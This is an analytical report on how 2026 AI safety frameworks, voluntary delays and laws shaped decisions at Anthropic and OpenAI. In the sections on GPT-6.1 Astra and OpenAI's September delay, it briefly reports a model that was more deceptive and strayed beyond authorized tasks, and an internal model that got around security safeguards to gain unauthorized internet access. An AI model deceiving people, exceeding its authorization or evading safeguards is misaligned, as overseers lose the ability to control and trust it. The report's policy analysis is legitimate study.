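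A more technical complaint concerned Amazon and Google, whose data centers run Claude. The ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against corporate spies, and critics argued that people at these companies might be able to steal Claude's weights without any state's help or any previously unknown software flaw. They did not think the standard's exemption for insiders could reasonably extend to another company's employees, or that its exemption for about ten exceptionally capable groups covered this case. Anthropic's report requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but it is much less clear whether those controls would stop a determined effort by the partner itself to steal them.

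### Mythos-class models, April to June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted access to models of this class until June because people might use them for cyberattacks. No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this restriction, because the policy had none for cyberattacks.

Anthropic once intended to set a threshold for cyber operations. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to keep studying the area so that a later version could include one, along with safeguards.

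The restriction on Mythos-class models resembles the phased release that Anthropic was then considering for models with advanced hacking abilities. But because Anthropic had not set a threshold for those abilities, it had to decide for itself when to impose and lift the restriction, and outsiders could not have cited the policy to object if it had released the model to everyone in April.

Version 3.1 of the policy, which made explicit that Anthropic could pause whenever it saw fit, took effect five days before the announcement, though the timing may be a coincidence.

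The case suggests that a company will sometimes hold back a model even when no rule forces it to. It also shows that a policy based on a short list of dangers can miss others. The first Claude model that Anthropic kept from the general public for safety reasons after adopting version 3.0 was dangerous in an area that wasn't on the list.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

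The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not clearly require this, because it has no tier for deception or for exceeding instructions.

The framework might still have applied indirectly. OpenAI had put an earlier Astra model in the Critical tier for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards even during development. If GPT-6.1 Astra was similarly good at hacking, a tendency to go beyond its authorized tasks would be a serious gap in those safeguards. But Jain cited the company's standards in alignment tests, not a tier. OpenAI had been rewriting the framework since August, so its managers may have applied standards it had not yet published. On the public evidence, the decision rested mainly on the managers' judgment rather than on the framework.

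OpenAI was probably right to hold the model back, but it also had a commercial reason to do so, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or does things they haven't authorized. This makes the decision weaker evidence that the company would make sacrifices for safety. A harder test of a company's commitment is whether it restricts a model that would help a terrorist but may be an excellent product for everyone else.

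Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also postponed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. This delay fits the framework better, since the Critical tier can require a halt to development. But an incident prompted it, and such a policy is supposed to make the company act before one happens.

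### Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in a week when several people were asking whether its models had crossed the threshold for automated research. Zinner reports that early that month, in a prospectus for its stock market listing, the company had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR suspected that the July models had already crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from them had been low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) was more certain that the threshold had been crossed, but she had not worked on METR's investigation or seen the unredacted version.

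Anthropic went ahead although it was not certain that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. The next day, the company declared in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold.

Version 2.2 would have made this release very difficult. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below AI R&D-5, the nearest equivalent threshold, it would have had to provide at least ASL-4 security, which is designed to prevent theft by states. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could release the model.

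Crossing the threshold has one definite procedural consequence under version 3.4. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed it and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must have at least one outside expert review the report and must ask for public comments within 30 days. If METR's suspicion about the July models was right, the August report would probably have needed such a review. METR did review two sections of that report, but it published its findings on automated research more than two months after the report. So even if the critics were right about the threshold, the policy required little more of Anthropic than it was already doing.

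### Anthropic's delays of November 30, 2026

Three weeks after that release, Amodei announced or disclosed four separate restraints in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They apply to different stages of a model's life:

- **Training.** Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next frontier model. It wants to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment first. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.
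- **General release.** Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. This pushed back some launches.
- **Internal use.** Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, and limited its use while staff tested it further and strengthened their monitoring.
- **Research on successors.** Anthropic will try out the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

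Some reports conflated these delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's public release. But in the passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the six weeks apply only to pretraining. Amodei doesn't give the length of the other two delays in the passages that Johnson quotes.

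Customers kept the models they already had, including Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also notes that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and expected this to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

Amodei said the training delay wasn't prompted by an incident, but by the next generation of models needing a higher standard of security and alignment than Anthropic had at the time. Version 3.4 of the policy contains no if-then commitment of this kind for training. It does require a delay in two competitive situations, but neither seems to have applied. The reason for the pause in general releases was similar. Amodei said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company made that judgment against a standard it hasn't published.

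The automated research threshold may still have influenced these decisions. Anthropic had declared only 20 days earlier that it had met this threshold. Its recommendations for the industry at that point include much stronger security and evidence that models have not acquired dangerous goals, and the training delay is for work on the same two problems. But Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations, so it could have gone ahead in November without breaking its policy.

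#### How much the delays cost

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, given how close his American rivals are. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, six weeks now brings as much progress as twelve did earlier.

The 14-day wait disrupts this research much less. If Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier every three months, the wait would keep each model out of the research for about 15% of the time before the next one arrives. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to require would keep each model out for between two-thirds and nearly all of that time.

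Anthropic is also giving up some of its capacity to build models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These reassignments may matter more than the six-week delay, because the work can continue after the delay ends.

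ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. We can't tell from this what investors thought of the delay itself, because the essay covered much else and rumors of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the weekend. But the rise suggests that a listed company can announce a safety delay without an immediate fall in its share price.

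Anthropic also had something to gain from the announcement. Nolan describes growing criticism from AI safety researchers, and more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. The transfer of staff makes a purely cosmetic pause less likely. Still, the public can't see Anthropic's training schedule, so it can't tell how much the pause delayed the company's work compared with what it would otherwise have done.

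### How far the policies explain these decisions

The evidence that an RSP changed a company's behavior is strongest for the protections against biological weapons. Anthropic published the requirement before it had a model that needed these protections and built them as its models came closer to needing them. A senior insider has also described how the requirement affected the work. In its own assessment, Anthropic says the policy made it develop stronger safeguards. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and that some companies built similar classifiers for biological weapons. The policy's influence on those companies is harder to establish, because METR was promoting the same idea and companies were making safety commitments to governments at about the same time.

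The policy worked there partly because the goal was within reach. Karnofsky concluded that a requirement motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. When Anthropic tried to prepare for ASL-4, he saw much less urgency. Staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

Nobody has yet seen whether a threshold could make a company accept a long and expensive pause. Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which no model had clearly triggered. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Anthropic did slow down on its own that November, for at least six weeks, but its policy didn't force it to.

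That leaves managers' discretion as the main explanation for the later delays. Discretion let Anthropic respond to cyberattack risks that its thresholds didn't cover, and let OpenAI respond to bad behavior that its tiers didn't measure. With the same discretion, a future chief executive, or the current one under more pressure, could decide differently without breaking any published rule.

| Case | What prompted the decision | What the policy required | What the company did | Delay | Threshold or discretion |
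|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 | ASL-3 protections | Added them, after narrowing the security standard | None reported | Threshold, with an early start by choice |
| Mythos-class models, April–June 2026 | Risk of cyberattacks | Nothing specific to cyberattack | Restricted access | About 8–12 weeks | Discretion |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | No clear requirement to shelve it | Shelved it and released a later model | Roughly a month | Mainly discretion |
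| OpenAI's most powerful models, September 2026 | A model gained unauthorized internet access | Possibly a halt, if the models were Critical | Postponed training | Not stated | Unclear; an incident prompted it |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Uncertainty about the automated-research threshold | No delay | Released it | None reported | Discretion |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Security and alignment below the standard Anthropic wanted | No delay | Postponed pretraining | At least six weeks | Discretion |
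| New Claude models, 2026 | Misuse classifiers not good enough | No delay | Paused general releases | Until the classifiers improve | Discretion |
| One internal Claude model, 2026 | Need for more testing and monitoring | No delay | Limited internal use | Not stated | Discretion |
| Future Claude models | Concern about AI speeding up its own development | No waiting period | Began a trial wait before using them to improve successors | 14 days per model | Discretion |

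## What keeps a company to its thresholds when rivals do not slow down?

The recent delays at Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly voluntary, so the companies could have decided against them. Anthropic's original policy was supposed to remove that choice with a promise to pause, but the company dropped the promise in February 2026.

### Anthropic's argument for the rewrite

Anthropic explains its reasoning at the start of the current policy:

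1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and society should care about the total.
2. If one developer pauses to build protections while others go ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
3. Anthropic therefore can't commit to the most demanding protections alone, and recommends them to the whole industry instead.

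When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it also noted how demanding these protections could become. RAND's researchers had called their highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

Total risk depends on every developer, but one developer's caution reduces some dangers much more than others. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so guarding three models well achieves little if a fourth is unguarded. One developer can do more to reduce the risk of sabotage by AI companies' own models. Suppose four developers each have an independent 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe in this way. The total yearly risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one of them stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls by almost a quarter, to 1 − 0.98³, or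 about 5.9%.

Anthropic's plans don't follow this pattern. It will keep its protections against novices who want to make known weapons whatever its rivals do, although a rival's model without them could undo much of the benefit. For models that might commit sabotage, where its own caution helps most directly, it expects to keep the risk low but plans only to report on it. Cost probably explains this better than the collective-action argument does, because Anthropic already has the weapons protections and found that it could run them at reasonable cost.

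The argument against pausing alone is strong for the multi-year pauses that the old policy might have required, but weak for short ones. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week pause halves its lead, while a year-long pause puts it nine months behind. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

If Anthropic paused, the fastest remaining developer would lead, and that might not be the least careful one. In 2026 it would probably have been OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which both have their own safety frameworks. A pause would not end safety research either, because Anthropic planned in 2023 to continue it with models it had already cleared, although a long pause might cost the company the revenue that funds this work.

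Lotz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in recent months and acknowledged that this put them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI released new frontier models within two months of its September delay, so the delay evidently didn't stop it from competing. But these delays lasted weeks or months, so they are weak evidence of how a year-long delay would affect a company.

Anthropic's premises don't fully support its conclusion. A company that can't promise a year-long pause can still make less demanding commitments. GovAI suggests minimum staffing or spending on safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the deployment of models above a certain capability.

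A company can also make its promises conditional. The old policy did this with its escape clause, and the new one does it with commitments that depend on competitors. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong protections, which it could lower if rivals didn't have similar ones, and now starts with weaker protections, which it raises if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because Anthropic usually doesn't know exactly what its rivals are doing.

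### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He didn't see the race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to race but all would be better off if all paused, so an agreement they could trust would help them all. He also didn't think better coordination among companies should be the main aim of these policies. He thought a company was more persuasive in asking for regulation when it was winning, since nobody could say it was asking only because it was behind.

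Karnofsky also objected to rigid promises in general. AI changes quickly, so a promise that looked sensible two years ago may now require the wrong thing. When the people who have to carry out a requirement find it unreasonable, they tend to follow its wording and ignore its purpose. Such a requirement can also take up the time of the people who care most about safety. He wanted the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", because he expected burdensome requirements with small benefits to turn people against safety work.

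He thought this was happening with the requirements beyond ASL-3. Anthropic had derived them from what would make the risk low, without asking what anyone could build in time. He had supported that approach in 2023, partly because he expected companies to object to anything unachievable and to revise their policies easily. Instead, he found that many people inside and outside Anthropic treated the first version as sacred. He didn't think the company could add its new Frontier Safety Roadmap to the old policy, because staff would have had two conflicting plans, one based on what was achievable and the other on what would make the risk very low.

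Karnofsky saw these effects first-hand, and his account is believable. But a promise to pause matters only when the protections aren't ready. Anthropic could not, within two years, build security that would withstand state attackers, so the promise would have been very expensive to keep, but that doesn't mean the danger it was meant for had gone away.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The policy always allowed Anthropic's board to change it, but many people had understood it as a firm commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some also told him that the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state hackers.

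Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collects these remarks and a written example. A critic complained that the policy didn't say clearly when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. After the policy was rewritten, Hubinger said he had only described where the lines were and had not claimed that they would never move.

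Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment. But he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of people making important plans because of it. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky's own statements had been consistent and that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which Habryka considered unworkable. But he still thought a company should be held accountable for breaking a promise, even one it should never have made.

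Both positions can be right. The employees' assurances helped Anthropic by making it easier for people worried about AI to work there or to stop criticizing it. If a company can benefit from an assurance and then withdraw it without consequence when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders should give its next assurance less weight.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but he concluded that it now had "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that cooperation with other companies and governments would be harder. It reminded him that many people had believed Anthropic promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. He also said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's training delay in November might count, depending on how long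 it lasts.

The old policy was a little harder to change than this suggests. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. Anthropic has since issued four more versions in less than five months, though with smaller changes.

Critics also worried that other companies would weaken their policies as Anthropic had. Mowshowitz expected them to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. GovAI feared that they would drop their promises to pause without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. Karnofsky hoped they would copy both changes, and thought little would be lost because no frontier company would have paused for long anyway. Google DeepMind had already taken a similar step in 2025.

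### GovAI's verdict

GovAI's researchers first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, and became more positive as they studied it. GovAI describes three things Anthropic could have done:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which would have meant falling behind;
- keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't;
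- drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports because no other frontier company was explaining its decisions in a structured way. The Frontier Safety Roadmap gave outsiders specific goals to check, whereas the old policy had mostly left ASL-4 undefined. Anthropic had not weakened any existing protection.

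GovAI's researchers worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Deploying one in breach of a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and perhaps led regulators to step in. The response will probably be milder if Anthropic acknowledges high risk in a Risk Report and justifies going ahead. The researchers were less troubled by this than some critics, since they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

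They also argued that if no company can act alone, as Anthropic's own reasoning holds, Anthropic should campaign hard for rules that bind every company. They thought its efforts fell short of that. They withheld final judgment, saying it would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies reacted.

Nine months later, the evidence on the first point is mixed. Anthropic has published its reports on schedule and let outsiders criticize them, and its chief executive has proposed much stricter laws. But METR's reviewers found the August report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

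### Who can overrule whom

If a company can rewrite its own rules, it matters who inside or outside it can object. Anthropic divides the powers like this:

| Who | What they can do | Limit on their power |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy | They need the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
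| Employees | Report violations, anonymously if they wish | They can't stop a release |
| Board | Approve changes to the policy, and Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | No vote on other Risk Reports |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Vote on the same Risk Reports, order outside reviews, approve reviewers | Consulted on policy changes, but has no vote |
| Outside reviewers | Publish their disagreements | They can't stop or delay a release |

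The policy presents the chief executive and the officer as equals but doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports of violations, so a weak officer would be a serious problem. As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets employees report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The company must investigate promptly, protect the person who reported, and update the board every quarter.

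At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, so many people could tell if the public version were misleading. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Employees probably have more influence by speaking publicly than by using the formal reporting channel, because a company that competes for a small number of researchers can't easily ignore a public protest by its staff.

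The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also elect a majority of Anthropic's board, so over time it could replace directors who let the company ignore its policy. But that is a slow way to stop a particular model, and Mowshowitz sees little reason to rely on the trust, given its members and Anthropic's past actions.

#### Outside reviewers

Under Anthropic's rules, a reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in the company. The people doing the review, and everyone above them, can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. Anthropic also doesn't want reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI companies. Reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights make necessary.

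Karnofsky explained why such a review becomes compulsory only at the automated-research threshold. He said an unfair reviewer could do great damage, because the company could not rebut the criticism without revealing secrets. Hardly anyone had experience with such reviews, and he wanted Anthropic to practice before it had to rely on them.

About once a year, a separate review checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the decisions were good. Anthropic could therefore pass after releasing a dangerous model if the necessary people had approved the documents.

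#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and so can look for things missing from the written material that an outside reviewer reads. Amodei promised this access in the autumn of 2026, and in October Anthropic gave it to six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry.

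OpenAI has made agreements with four groups, including METR, each of which works within an agreed scope. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for such work include time to fix problems before findings are published. That delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a model is unsafe to release, because the model might be on sale by the time the finding is public.

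Embedded evaluators have already learned more than outsiders could, as METR did when it measured how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. But they can only inform people and embarrass the company, not stop a release. They have access because Anthropic invited them, and nothing in its policy prevents it from ending the arrangement.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. All three jurisdictions use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether it is covered.

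| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes, if its revenue is over $500 million | Yes, if its revenue is over $500 million | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| Lighter testing for less risky models? | Left to the framework | Left to the framework | Yes |
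| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforceable from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

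SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its own safety framework, but it doesn't set the thresholds or the protections. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework forbids a release, the developer can weaken the framework first.

Anthropic has also separated its voluntary policy from its legal duties, which it covers in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore does not automatically violate SB 53. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a dishonest Risk Report could violate the law.

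**New York's RAISE Act** is now close to SB 53, after amendments the governor negotiated. One difference is that developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the old promise to pause. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can choose to sign the Code to show that they are doing so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so Anthropic still has something like the commitment in Europe that it removed from its own policy. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable,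 so one that wants to release a model can set lenient criteria.

The Code also has the same tiers of testing as the early Responsible Scaling Policies. Developers can run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at set points during development, but need a full assessment before they put a model on the market. They can skip some of the work, including evaluation by independent evaluators, if they can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already had the full process. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it cleared Claude Sonnet 5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.

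The American penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion as much as €600 million, which would be significant even for a very large developer.

There has been little enforcement so far. As of early December 2026, New York's law isn't in force, the EU has been able to fine these developers for only four months, and no fine under SB 53 or the EU rules is widely known. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't required for that model. As the dispute shows, requiring companies to follow their own frameworks gives their lawyers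 a reason to keep the promises in them vague, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise.

### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

Amodei now argues that only a law can solve the problem, because voluntary restraint fails if a single company refuses to join in. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he wants from Congress:

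- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- compulsory testing by government agencies or organizations they license;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, such as a waiting period before a new model can work on its successors;
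- some control over how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the testing proposal, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. None of the American laws in the table gives officials that power. The proposal would also move the decision away from people who have a product to sell. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

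Dario Amodei doesn't want a federal law to replace stricter state laws or protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but doubts the premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

It is unclear whether Congress will regulate AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Still, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation when it rewrote its policy in February, and that part of its argument is now weaker.

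### A shared limit based on predicting text

OpenAI has proposed a limit that companies could adopt without waiting for a law. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. In November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

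In pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

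Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This is an if-then commitment like those of 2023, except that every company would use the same condition. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

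Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while models have outgrown many benchmarks. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on raw computation like the one in SB 53 misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers it a much better basis than computation for this reason. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to make the proposal credible, although they show competitors where the company stands.

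#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks in detail.

The biggest problem with a limit on loss is that loss measures only pretraining. Models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they practice tasks such as coding and get rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

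A limit on pre-training perplexity is also easy to cheat. A developer could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could surely be extremely capable but would be bad at predicting ordinary text.

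Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The proposal still has some use despite these problems. Pachocki had acknowledged several of them, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress that happens outside pretraining, and he never suggested relying on perplexity alone. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They also think perplexity is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, which is roughly what Anthropic recommends to the industry. They seem right about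 this, because people can honestly disagree about an argument much more easily than about a number.

Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people care about but much harder to measure. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could estimate the speedup only roughly. A company near a limit based on such an estimate would have as much room to dispute whether it had reached that limit as it has under its own policy today.

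Competing developers who agree to hold back their products may also violate antitrust law. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Pachocki's plan may reduce this risk because each company would adopt the limits individually, but the companies would still see one another choosing the same limits. A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem.
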